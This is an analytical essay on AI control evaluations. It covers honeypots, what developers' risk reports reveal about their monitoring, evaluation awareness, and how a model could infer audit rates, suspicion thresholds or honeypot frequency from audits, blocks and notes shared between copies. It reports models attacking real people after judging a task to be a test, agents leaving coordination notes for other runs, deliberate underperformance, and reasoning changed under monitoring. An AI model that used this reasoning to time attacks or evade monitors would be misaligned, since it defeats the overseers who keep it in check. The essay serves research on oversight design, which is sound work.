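*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested honeypots on AI agents, using small language models that tried to steal records from a mock service. In two exploratory sessions, an agent ignored every decoy because it found a real leaked key first. The main experiment therefore tested a fake key in the same place as the real one. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when the real key was there. When the fake key replaced it, the agent stole nothing, and it was detected in 19 of 20 sessions because it used the fake key. Removing the real key without replacing it also stopped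 every theft, so the honeypot added detection but no measurable prevention.

Overseers should count only the honeypots a model would come across when they calculate h. If a company plants 20 honeypots per real opportunity but a model would come across only two of them, the effective ratio is two. A red team that knows only the official figure of 20 could be deterred when a better-informed one would attack.

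In another of Ghifiardi's runs, an honest agent took the bait even though it already had the correct key. Human users rarely have a reason to touch a honeypot, but an AI agent may use whatever looks helpful, so taking the bait doesn't prove that it is scheming. Ghifiardi's runs used small models on local computers, and frontier models may behave differently.

More capable agents may also be better at recognising honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attacker that identified 97% of a set of publicly available honeypots when given clues about them, and 19% without the clues. If it never mistook a real system for a honeypot, a real opportunity would be about 33 times as likely as a honeypot to be judged real with the clues (the likelihood ratio), and 1.2 times as likely without them. For a violator whose gain is 20 times its loss, deterrence would require about 670 honeypots per real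 opportunity with the clues, compared with about 25 without.

### Measuring whether the red team can tell

A deployed model that never takes a honeypot may be honest, deterred or good at recognising honeypots. A control evaluation can distinguish deterrence from recognition, because the evaluators can include opportunities that count as real in the test and let the red team decline them. A red team that declines both the honeypots and the real opportunities is deterred, while one that takes only the real opportunities can recognise honeypots.

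Dividing the share of real opportunities the red team takes by the share of honeypots it takes gives an estimate of L. If it takes 30% of the real opportunities and 10% of the honeypots, the ratio is 3, and a violator whose gain is 20 times its loss would stop attacking only if it faced more than 60 honeypots per real opportunity. The ratio may change with what the red team knows, since a team that expects many honeypots will probably demand stronger evidence that an opportunity is real before it acts. The evaluator should therefore run the test both with the frequency disclosed and with it withheld, planting the same number of honeypots each time.

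## What have developers published about their own monitoring?

AI companies publish reports on how they monitor their models. Later models can learn from these reports in training, and a model with web access can look them up. A deployed model may therefore know about its oversight even though nobody briefed it, so an evaluator can't decide what it knows the way they can with a red team.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several risk reports. The first, a pilot (Anthropic, 2025), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In February 2026, the company published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and the first *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) in a regular series. Reports in this series are due every three to six months and cover all the company's models, including those it runs only internally.

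### Which facts are public

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the second in that series, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic names two versions of Claude Opus as its monitors and gives the rates at which they sample internal traffic. The blog also reports that a second stage filters out false alarms, and that researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, each a record of what an agent did during a task.

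A model that had read this commentary would learn which models do the monitoring and roughly how much work people review. The commentary does not mention a suspicion threshold or a honeypot frequency.

The figure of 50 is of limited use without the total volume of work. With 50 audits a week, the company in the earlier worked example catches 28% of harmful actions when its model performs 10,000 honest actions a week, but it would catch only 3% if the model performed a million. A model given only the number of audits could not distinguish these cases.

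A model that knows the sampling rates still can't tell whether a monitor will read its current session. The monitors' names could be more useful, because customers can use one of the two, Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, and studies the models' behaviour after deployment. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an October 2026 OpenAI publication on how the company tests its monitors. The tests use recorded and simulated incidents, some of which involve AI agents trying to evade or disable the monitoring. Reading about these tests would reveal to a model that OpenAI had prepared for hostile models, but not how well the monitors had performed.

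### Text withheld from models

Anthropic leaves some passages out of the public versions of its reports. In the 2025 pilot, it said it removed text that might help people misuse a model, and commercially sensitive text if publishing it would not do enough good to outweigh the commercial risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same two reasons. Both concern human readers, such as criminals and competitors.

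According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of the report to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. The blogger found this reasonable but considered it a further loss of transparency.

A developer has to make this choice before it publishes, because nobody can recall every copy of a text once other sites have quoted it. The security blog had reproduced Anthropic's sampling rates within a day. The developer could instead publish the weaknesses and filter them out of its own training data, but it would have to find every quotation and paraphrase. Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop a model from finding the text through a web search, or keep it out of other developers' training data.

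A model can learn from redactions that Anthropic has withheld something about its monitoring. The February report's contents list includes an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]", and a news story on Webull says Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. Knowing that something was withheld might prompt a scheming model to look for weaknesses, but looking is risky. In the Tularosa study, the red teamers who knew that there might be deception looked for it and set off more alerts.

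Redaction also hides details only from a model that relies on public text. Anthropic makes the redacted passages available to its technical employees generally, so a model with access to the same internal files could read them.

### What Anthropic assumes its models know

Anthropic's case for low risk depends more on what its models can do than on what they know about its monitoring. In its April report, the company examines "covert capabilities" to judge both whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. These are the skills a model would need to deceive its overseers, such as keeping secrets or reasoning in ways that don't show in its written thoughts. Anthropic believes it would have seen warning signs if its earlier models had misaligned goals, because they could not have hidden those goals reliably across so much use. That argument could hold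 even if the models knew exactly how the company monitored them, provided they lacked the skill to exploit that knowledge.

Anthropic allows for one exception, in which a misaligned model might decide that it can't risk being caught and either do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months. Its good behaviour would then not be enough to show that it was aligned. Anthropic considers this scenario very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6. Such a model would be the deterred violator of the inspection games, so a public report that made the monitoring look strong could deter it from acting and make it harder to find.

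The August report's argument about misalignment has eight main claims, and none of them is that models are ignorant of their oversight. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations Anthropic lists include that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. If evaluation awareness is more common, models understand at least one part of their oversight, the tests, better than Anthropic's researchers think.

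The August report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, so at least one model has seen some version of Anthropic's argument about its own oversight. A model doesn't remember in one conversation what it read in another, but later models can be trained on a published report.

### What outside reviewers have seen

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen much that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and development (R&D). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then assessed the August report's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's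 Risk Report* (2026) covered the same report's section on automated R&D.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, and further evidence in writing and in conversation | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| METR, March 2026 | The unredacted report, other materials, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Evidence generally clear, but more analysis would help in places |
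| METR, May 2026 | Additional non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Risk probably low, but the evidence could not rule out misalignment |
| METR, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

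The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, matters most for control evaluations. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, their knowledge of oversight will matter more as they get better at using it.

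Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People and models that relied on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. This would make a scheming model needlessly cautious, but it would also leave the public overconfident.

The review revealed that the monitoring was weaker than the public had believed, without explaining how it could fail. A scheming model that reads the review may find an attack more attractive, but it gets no help in planning one.

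### Accountability and secrecy

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside review is important but worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers haven't settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If this is right, a few reviewers with private access can't replace open evidence, because the field is still working out what counts as good evidence.

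Publication also lets outsiders hold a company to what it has said. In February, Anthropic rated one of its risks "very low". In August, after discovering a problem it had missed, it decided the rating should have been "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* remarks that it is unusual for one safety report to correct another. Outsiders would not have known that the February rating needed correcting if it had been private.

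Much of this disclosure is voluntary. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A general rule that developers should hide their monitoring from models would give a less forthcoming company an easy excuse to hide its failures from everyone else.

The case for secrecy is strongest for specific, unrepaired weaknesses. Describing one could help a scheming model a great deal. It would also help outside researchers, but most readers need to know only that the weakness exists and how serious it is. Naming the monitor helps a scheming model less, and it lets outsiders ask whether an older model can effectively monitor a newer one. Anthropic's choice to publish the monitors and sampling rates but withhold the weaknesses is therefore defensible. As in the economic theory of secret tests, partial disclosure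 can be better than full disclosure or complete secrecy.

Developers also have less reason to keep a monitoring weakness secret once they have fixed it. A METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026, and by August Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses the employee found. METR also took part in a test of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the results, published in October 2026, showed weaknesses too. Developers could publish more about weaknesses they have fixed, although the published details might still point to similar, undiscovered ones.

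Outside reviewers ease the conflict because they can read the withheld text and publish a judgement that doesn't repeat it. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the review. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers who see only the published reviews can't know whether the company has blocked others.

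For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted text. METR used similar terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control.

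Readers can tell from these terms that something is missing, but they still have to trust the reviewer about what it means. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR acknowledging that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its November conclusions about risk.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR hasn't earned the trust placed in it. The essay responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, and Gyges thinks Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and would fail the independence rules that bind accountants. METR itself has disclosed that some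 of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs.

METR's critical reviews in May and October show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in print. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, so the point about authority still stands. Gyges's objection is a reason to want a more independent reviewer, perhaps a public body with a legal right of access, but not a reason to publish unrepaired weaknesses where models can read them.

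### How far public text can take a model

Public descriptions of monitoring go out of date quickly. The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026 and came out on 14 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) dates the announcement to 31 August. A model that relied on the report would therefore have underestimated the monitoring within 17 days of the report's publication. A model that learned the report's contents in training would be further behind, because developers finish collecting most training data well before they deploy the model. Web access shortens the delay, but overseers could notice a model searching for details of its own monitoring.

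The text can also be wrong when it is first published. Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it three days later. One correction clarified that red-teaming had covered only one key component of a system for monitoring reinforcement learning. Training on the first version might give a model the false information that the whole system had been red-teamed.

The same correction matters to anyone using such a report to judge measured safety. The full system does better than the test suggests if other components catch attacks that the tested one misses, but it may do worse if the tested component sees only part of the work.

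Finally, a model may know the published facts but not which ones apply to it. Anthropic's August report covers internal and external use separately, and a model may not be able to tell whether it is working for its developer, working for a customer or being tested.

Suppose a company audits 90% of actions in one setting and 10% in another, and audits always recognise harm. A model that gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 4 if caught should attack only if it expects an audit rate below 20%. If it knows both rates but thinks the two settings are equally likely, it expects a rate of 50% and should not attack in either. To attack, it would need to be more than 87.5% sure that it was in the 10% setting. A red team that knows both the rates and its setting can attack whenever audits are rare, so an evaluator who reveals both gives the red team more information than a model would get from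 the published rates alone.

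## What can a deployed model work out about its oversight while it is working?

A model that knows nothing about its oversight in advance may still pick up clues as it works. A task might look artificial, an action might fail for no obvious reason, or a reviewer might leave a comment. Most research on this is about whether models can tell a test from real use, and recent models often can. They learn little from this about the suspicion threshold, the audit budget or the monitor. They can learn about those from experience only if they see some of their overseers' decisions.

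### From multiple-choice questions to realistic work

Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) was an early benchmark for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. In one part, the model reads a text and judges whether it comes from testing or deployment. In 2025 Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, the narrower ability to recognise a test, by asking frontier models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. According to Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the models did much better than chance. Their judgements correlated strongly with people's, and the clues included testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation.

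Asking a model "Does this look like a test?" suggests to it that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by examining the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. It uses a linear probe, which takes the average difference in this activity between testing and deployment contexts and scores new prompts by how far they show the same difference. On the testing-or-deployment part of Laine and colleagues' dataset, a randomly chosen test prompt had an 82% chance of scoring as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing would give 50%, and prompt length alone gave 58%.

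Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. The probe classified 37% of the prompts in the first set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of those in the other three. The team suspects that it flagged fewer prompts in the first set because they are short and describe realistic situations.

More realistic tests are harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI lab, where a misaligned model might sabotage safety research. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 all performed close to chance at distinguishing transcripts of these tests from real use.

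Later models seem to suspect much more often that they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast.

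These figures don't form a single trend, because the tasks and the definitions of awareness differ. The 96% also includes every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was. To know how well the model can tell tests from ordinary work, we would need to know how often it considers this during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicion would be unrelated to whether it was being tested.

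### Tests are rare in deployment

Researchers usually measure how well models recognise tests by using roughly equal numbers of tests and real tasks, but a deployed model mostly does real tasks. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. If 1% of its tasks are tests, then out of 10,000 tasks it identifies 90 tests and wrongly suspects 990 real tasks, so it is right only about 8% of the time when it thinks it is being tested.

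When the model thinks a task is real, however, it is right 99.9% of the time. This is mostly because tests are rare. A model that ignored every clue and always assumed its work was real would be right 99% of the time. The clues reduce the chance that an apparently real task is a test from 1% to about 0.1%. That reduction could matter to a scheming model that would lose a lot if caught.

The model also has to know roughly how common tests are, so it again has to estimate how often the overseers plant honeypots. Even a model that is good at classifying transcripts could be badly wrong about its own situation if that estimate were far too high or too low.

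Mythos 5 made such an error during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, when it attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes one passage of reasoning from the original incident in which the model thought the website it was using was more likely to be real.

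Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A model's written claim that it is in a test may therefore be mistaken, and may not be the reason for what it does. Evaluators who tell a red team that an opportunity is fake give it a certainty that a deployed model would rarely have.

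### Awareness in words, in internal activity and in behaviour

A model may write in its reasoning that it suspects it is being tested. Its internal activity may also differ between tests and real use, regardless of what it writes. Neither shows that the suspicion affects the model's behavior, so researchers have to measure that separately.

Donnelly and colleagues report an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in which two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions. When AISI asked the models after an interaction whether they had been in an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the models mentioned an evaluation without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have thought that awareness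 had dropped by about four-fifths.

The higher figure may overstate how often models recognise a test unprompted, since a model may do so only when asked. Unprompted mentions give a lower bound on recognition, and may become less informative as models get better at reasoning without writing anything down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网 also reports. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

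Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared signs of test awareness in the written answers and internal activity of six open-weight models. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's answers were rated "none", the lowest rating. But a linear probe on internal activity could distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations in all six models. Given a random benchmark prompt and a random real conversation, the probe at each model's best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time.

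Across individual prompts, the probe's score was only weakly correlated with the rating of the answer. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In four of the six models, an arbitrary direction in the model's internal activity did better than the probe. Few answers showed any awareness, so there was also little variation for the probe to predict.

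A probe can find a difference between two kinds of text even if the model has concluded nothing about its situation. Heidari and colleagues found some difference even in the base versions of the Olmo models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and it became clearer after the next stage of training. Still, the difference was connected to what the models wrote. When the researchers altered the internal activity of four models to make it more like the activity during an evaluation, the models mentioned tests more often.

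### Testing the detectors on a model with a secret mark

It is hard to check whether a probe detects a model's unstated awareness of being tested, because nobody knows which prompts the model recognised as tests. To make this easier to determine, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning.

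How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers when the model received no information about the setting, and in 94% when the instructions described the interaction as an evaluation. The researchers also tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool, but none did so reliably. They had built all of these tools on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant.

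This result is discouraging for evaluators who hope to detect unstated awareness, but the test covers only one modified model. Training a model to hide its recognition may also change how it represents that recognition, so failing to find the signal here doesn't prove that the same tools would fail on an ordinary model.

The modified model recognised exam questions far more readily than agentic tests. It produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge exam and in 15% of real user conversations, but on almost none of the tasks in two tests of AI agents, whose work overseers most need to monitor. On one of these agent tests, the original Qwen model wrote in 13.5% of cases that somebody might be evaluating it. The training may have taught the model to reserve the sign for exam-like questions.

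### When awareness changes what a model does

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript from an automated audit, and another model judges whether such awareness shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it was judged to have done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

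cheema objects that the figure doesn't show how the choices changed. Awareness might make a model behave much better during tests, in which case the audit would understate the risk. It might also lead the model to do something harmful because it thinks that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did. To measure the effect, evaluators would have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion while keeping the task the same.

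Experiments that do this have given mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who added or removed thoughts about evaluation in models' reasoning and changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a plain statement in the prompt can affect a model's behaviour more than a change to its internal activity. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while altering the model's activity along the direction the probes had found recovered less than 5%. The probes could recognise test prompts, but what they detected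 seems to have had little effect on this behaviour.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes changed its written reasoning when told it was being monitored, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "metagaming" as written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This becomes "oversight gaming" only if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. Both measures miss anything the model doesn't write down.

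Evaluation awareness already limits what some safety tests can show. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that they doubted their tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further work. Control evaluations largely avoid this problem because the red team is told to attack.

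### Why recognising a test doesn't reveal a threshold

According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, situational awareness includes two abilities that help a model avoid detection. One is noticing a test or other oversight, and the other is noticing details such as what the monitor looks for. A model could be excellent at noticing oversight without knowing any of these details.

Suppose a monitor scores actions from 1 to 10, and a model considers ten thresholds equally likely. Identifying the right one takes about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Whether the model is in a test or in deployment is a yes-or-no question, so the answer provides at most one bit. If the overseers use the same threshold in both settings, the answer provides no information about the threshold. Even if they used the five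 lower thresholds only in tests and the five higher only in deployment, a model that recognised its setting perfectly would still have five possible thresholds left.

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that the difference between a model's behaviour in evaluation and in deployment is limited by how much information its internal activity contains about which setting it is in. The proof treats oversight as either present or absent, so it doesn't directly cover thresholds or budgets, but the same reasoning applies to them. A model can't adjust its behaviour to the true threshold if nothing it has seen depends on that threshold.

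Santos-Grueiro also warns that weak clues can add up over a long interaction. This is more of a concern for a fixed threshold than for one the overseers redraw for each action.

### What a model can learn from audit outcomes

A model that never sees the outcome of an audit can't learn the audit rate from experience. Its observations are the same whether people review 1% of its actions or 50%, so even 10,000 actions give it no reason to revise its initial estimate of the rate.

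Suppose the model can see whether each action was audited, and the overseers audit at random. If it sees no audits in 60 actions, the rule of three used earlier for catch rates puts the upper limit on the audit rate at 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be 4%, 1% or zero. At a rate of 1%, the model would have a 55% chance of seeing no audits in 60 actions, so it can't conclude that nobody is checking.

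Sixty outcomes would be just enough for the violator in the earlier deterrence example, which should attack only if the audit rate is below 5%. A violator that stands to lose 99 times its gain needs to know that the rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 outcomes without an audit. If the true rate were just under 1%, this violator would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no audit in 300 actions.

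A model that occasionally sees an audit can't quickly work out the audit rate either. One audit in 60 actions gives an estimate of 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7.7%.

The model also has to notice every audit. If only one audit in ten leaves a visible trace, 60 actions without a trace put a 5% limit on the rate of visible audits, and so a limit of 50% on the rate of all audits. In general, if a share v of audits is visible, n actions without a visible audit give an upper limit of about

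3 / (n × v).

To use this formula, the model has to know v, and it can't learn v by counting the audits that it sees.

Auditing the most suspicious actions also makes it harder for a model to learn how often harmful actions are audited. The company in the worked example audits 1% of honest actions and 37% of harmful ones. A model that behaves well and sees every outcome will eventually learn the 1%, but it would have to take harmful actions to learn the 37% from experience. It has only a 25% chance of taking three without being caught, and even then a detection rate as high as 63% would remain plausible.

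A deployed model can therefore learn more from experience about random audits than about targeted ones. A scheming model gives up little by working honestly, and it can learn how often overseers audit at random while it does so. To learn how often they audit suspicious actions, it has to take such actions, which the audits are meant to catch.

### Memory and shared notes

These calculations assume that the model remembers what it has seen. If it takes 20 actions per session and remembers nothing from earlier sessions, it never has more than 20 outcomes to learn from. A session without an audit lets it rule out only audit rates above about 14%. If it can keep notes, three sessions without an audit lower that limit to 5%.

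Copies of a model could estimate the audit rate much more precisely by sharing notes than one copy could alone. Suppose the true rate is 1% and 100 copies each record 60 outcomes. Together they would see about 60 audits in 6,000 actions, enough to estimate the rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. An evaluator who gives a single red-team model one session without notes would not test for this.

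iTnews reports that during AISI's July tests, a Mythos 5 agent left other agents running the same test written instructions on how to coordinate. The incident shows that agents can pass information between runs, but not that a model has used this ability to estimate an audit rate.

Shared notes are useful only while the oversight stays the same. If some copies work for customers and others for the developer, combining their records could give an average that is wrong for both. The overseers may also be able to read the notes, and a record of which actions people had audited would itself be suspicious.

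### Visible blocking

Blocking usually gives a model more information than auditing because an action that doesn't go through is hard to miss. If the model knew exactly how suspicious each action would look to the monitor, each visible decision could at best halve the range of possible thresholds, so four decisions could be enough to distinguish between ten possible thresholds. But a model normally sees its action and not the action's score. From a block, it learns only that the score was above the threshold and that this kind of action is risky, not what the threshold is.

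A block may also look like an ordinary failure, as the decoys did to the experts in the first Tularosa exercise. Suppose 5% of a model's actions fail for technical reasons and the monitor blocks another 1% with the same error message. In 1,000 actions, the model sees about 60 failures instead of 50, a difference that could be due to chance. A message that names the monitor or explains the decision would remove this uncertainty, and might also help the model guess which model wrote the message.

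Whether the model can continue after a block also matters. According to OpenAI's system card, the company's internal monitoring alerts people, who can stop the work. A model stopped this way has learned something about its oversight but may have no chance to use it. If the monitor instead blocks one action and lets the model continue, the model can take the block into account in everything it does next. A red team should therefore see the same messages the deployed model would, and its session should end when the model's would.

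### What a model could infer about each part of the oversight

Even a model that recognises many honeypots will find it hard to learn how common they are. Suppose it suspects 18% of the opportunities it meets. If it detects 90% of honeypots and wrongly suspects 10% of real opportunities, then 10% of the opportunities are honeypots. If it wrongly suspects 18% of real opportunities, there may be no honeypots at all. To find its error rate, the model would need to learn afterwards which opportunities were fake, and overseers have little reason to tell it.

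The table covers what a model could infer while working and leaves out anything somebody tells it directly. The evidence ratings concern whether current models could make each inference in practice.

| Piece of knowledge | What would have to be true for a model to infer it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion threshold | It sees which actions the monitor blocks or flags, can estimate their scores, and the threshold stays fixed long enough for it to learn. | Weak. Ghalme and colleagues showed that people's results can reveal a lender's secret rule, but recognising a test is a different skill. |
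| Audit budget | It sees which actions people audit, and can remember or share enough outcomes. To turn a rate into a number of audits, it must also know the total volume of work. | Weak. The statistics are sound, but they apply only if audits are visible. Experience of honest work may not reveal the rate for suspicious actions. |
| Which model does the monitoring | It sees the monitor's name or enough of its writing to recognise it, or correctly guesses that its developer uses one of its own models. | Moderate for guessing the family, since Anthropic monitors Claude with Claude. Weak for identifying the exact version from experience. |
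| Honeypot frequency | It can distinguish honeypots from real opportunities, knows how often it makes mistakes, and meets a representative sample of both. | Moderate for suspecting individual tests, though Souly and colleagues found realistic ones hard to recognise. Weak for the frequency, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that models can be wrong about what is simulated. |

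## How should an evaluator decide what the red team may know?

An evaluator can tell the red team more than a deployed model is likely to find out, or only what the model could plausibly know. Telling the red team more guards against surprises, while limiting it to what the model could plausibly know gives a better estimate of how the oversight will perform in use. The choice depends on how easily the overseers could replace a secret after a leak and how good their evidence is that the model doesn't know it.

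### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that an enemy should be able to steal the whole system without causing trouble. Security should depend only on the key, a small secret that the two sides choose. Another was that keys should be easy to change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, treats these two rules as advice for any security system. Every secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets, and its owners should be able to replace them easily.

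The mathematician Claude Shannon stated the principle precisely in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system", which Petitcolas calls Shannon's maxim. Under this assumption, the enemy knows every encryption method the sender might use and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender drew. Shannon answered the objection that real enemies often know less by calling the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because one must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

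Shannon compared this to game theory, which assumes that the opponent finds out a player's strategy. In the inspection games, too, the opponent knows the inspector's strategy, and the result of the random draw stays secret, as the key does in a cipher.

To follow the principle, a developer has to design and test its oversight as if the model knew how it worked, but it doesn't have to publish the details.

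### What counts as the key

In AI oversight, random draws are the best secrets to rely on because they are easier to replace than other secrets. If the overseers learn that a model has seen this week's list of audits, they can draw another list with almost no effort.

| Secret | How the overseers could replace it after a leak |
|---|---|
| Randomly drawn thresholds or audits | Draw again |
| The monitor's instructions | Rewrite them and test the monitor again |
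| Which opportunities are honeypots | Build new honeypots |
| A fixed threshold | Move it, and accept more audits or a lower catch rate |
| The audit rate or honeypot frequency | Pay for more audits or honeypots, or make do with fewer |
| Which model does the monitoring | Find, test and deploy another suitable model |

In the earlier worked example, the company could respond to a leaked threshold by lowering it from 2.33 to 2.05, but it would then need 200 audits a week instead of 100. Raising it to 2.58 would require only 50 audits a week, but the catch rate against a red team that doesn't adapt would fall from 37% to 28%.

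Changing the monitor may be harder still, since a company may have only a few suitable models. It could pick one of them at random for each action, making the monitor's identity a key. But keeping that identity secret would hide less than it appears to if the models tend to miss the same things, and the correlated errors of frontier models suggest that they do.

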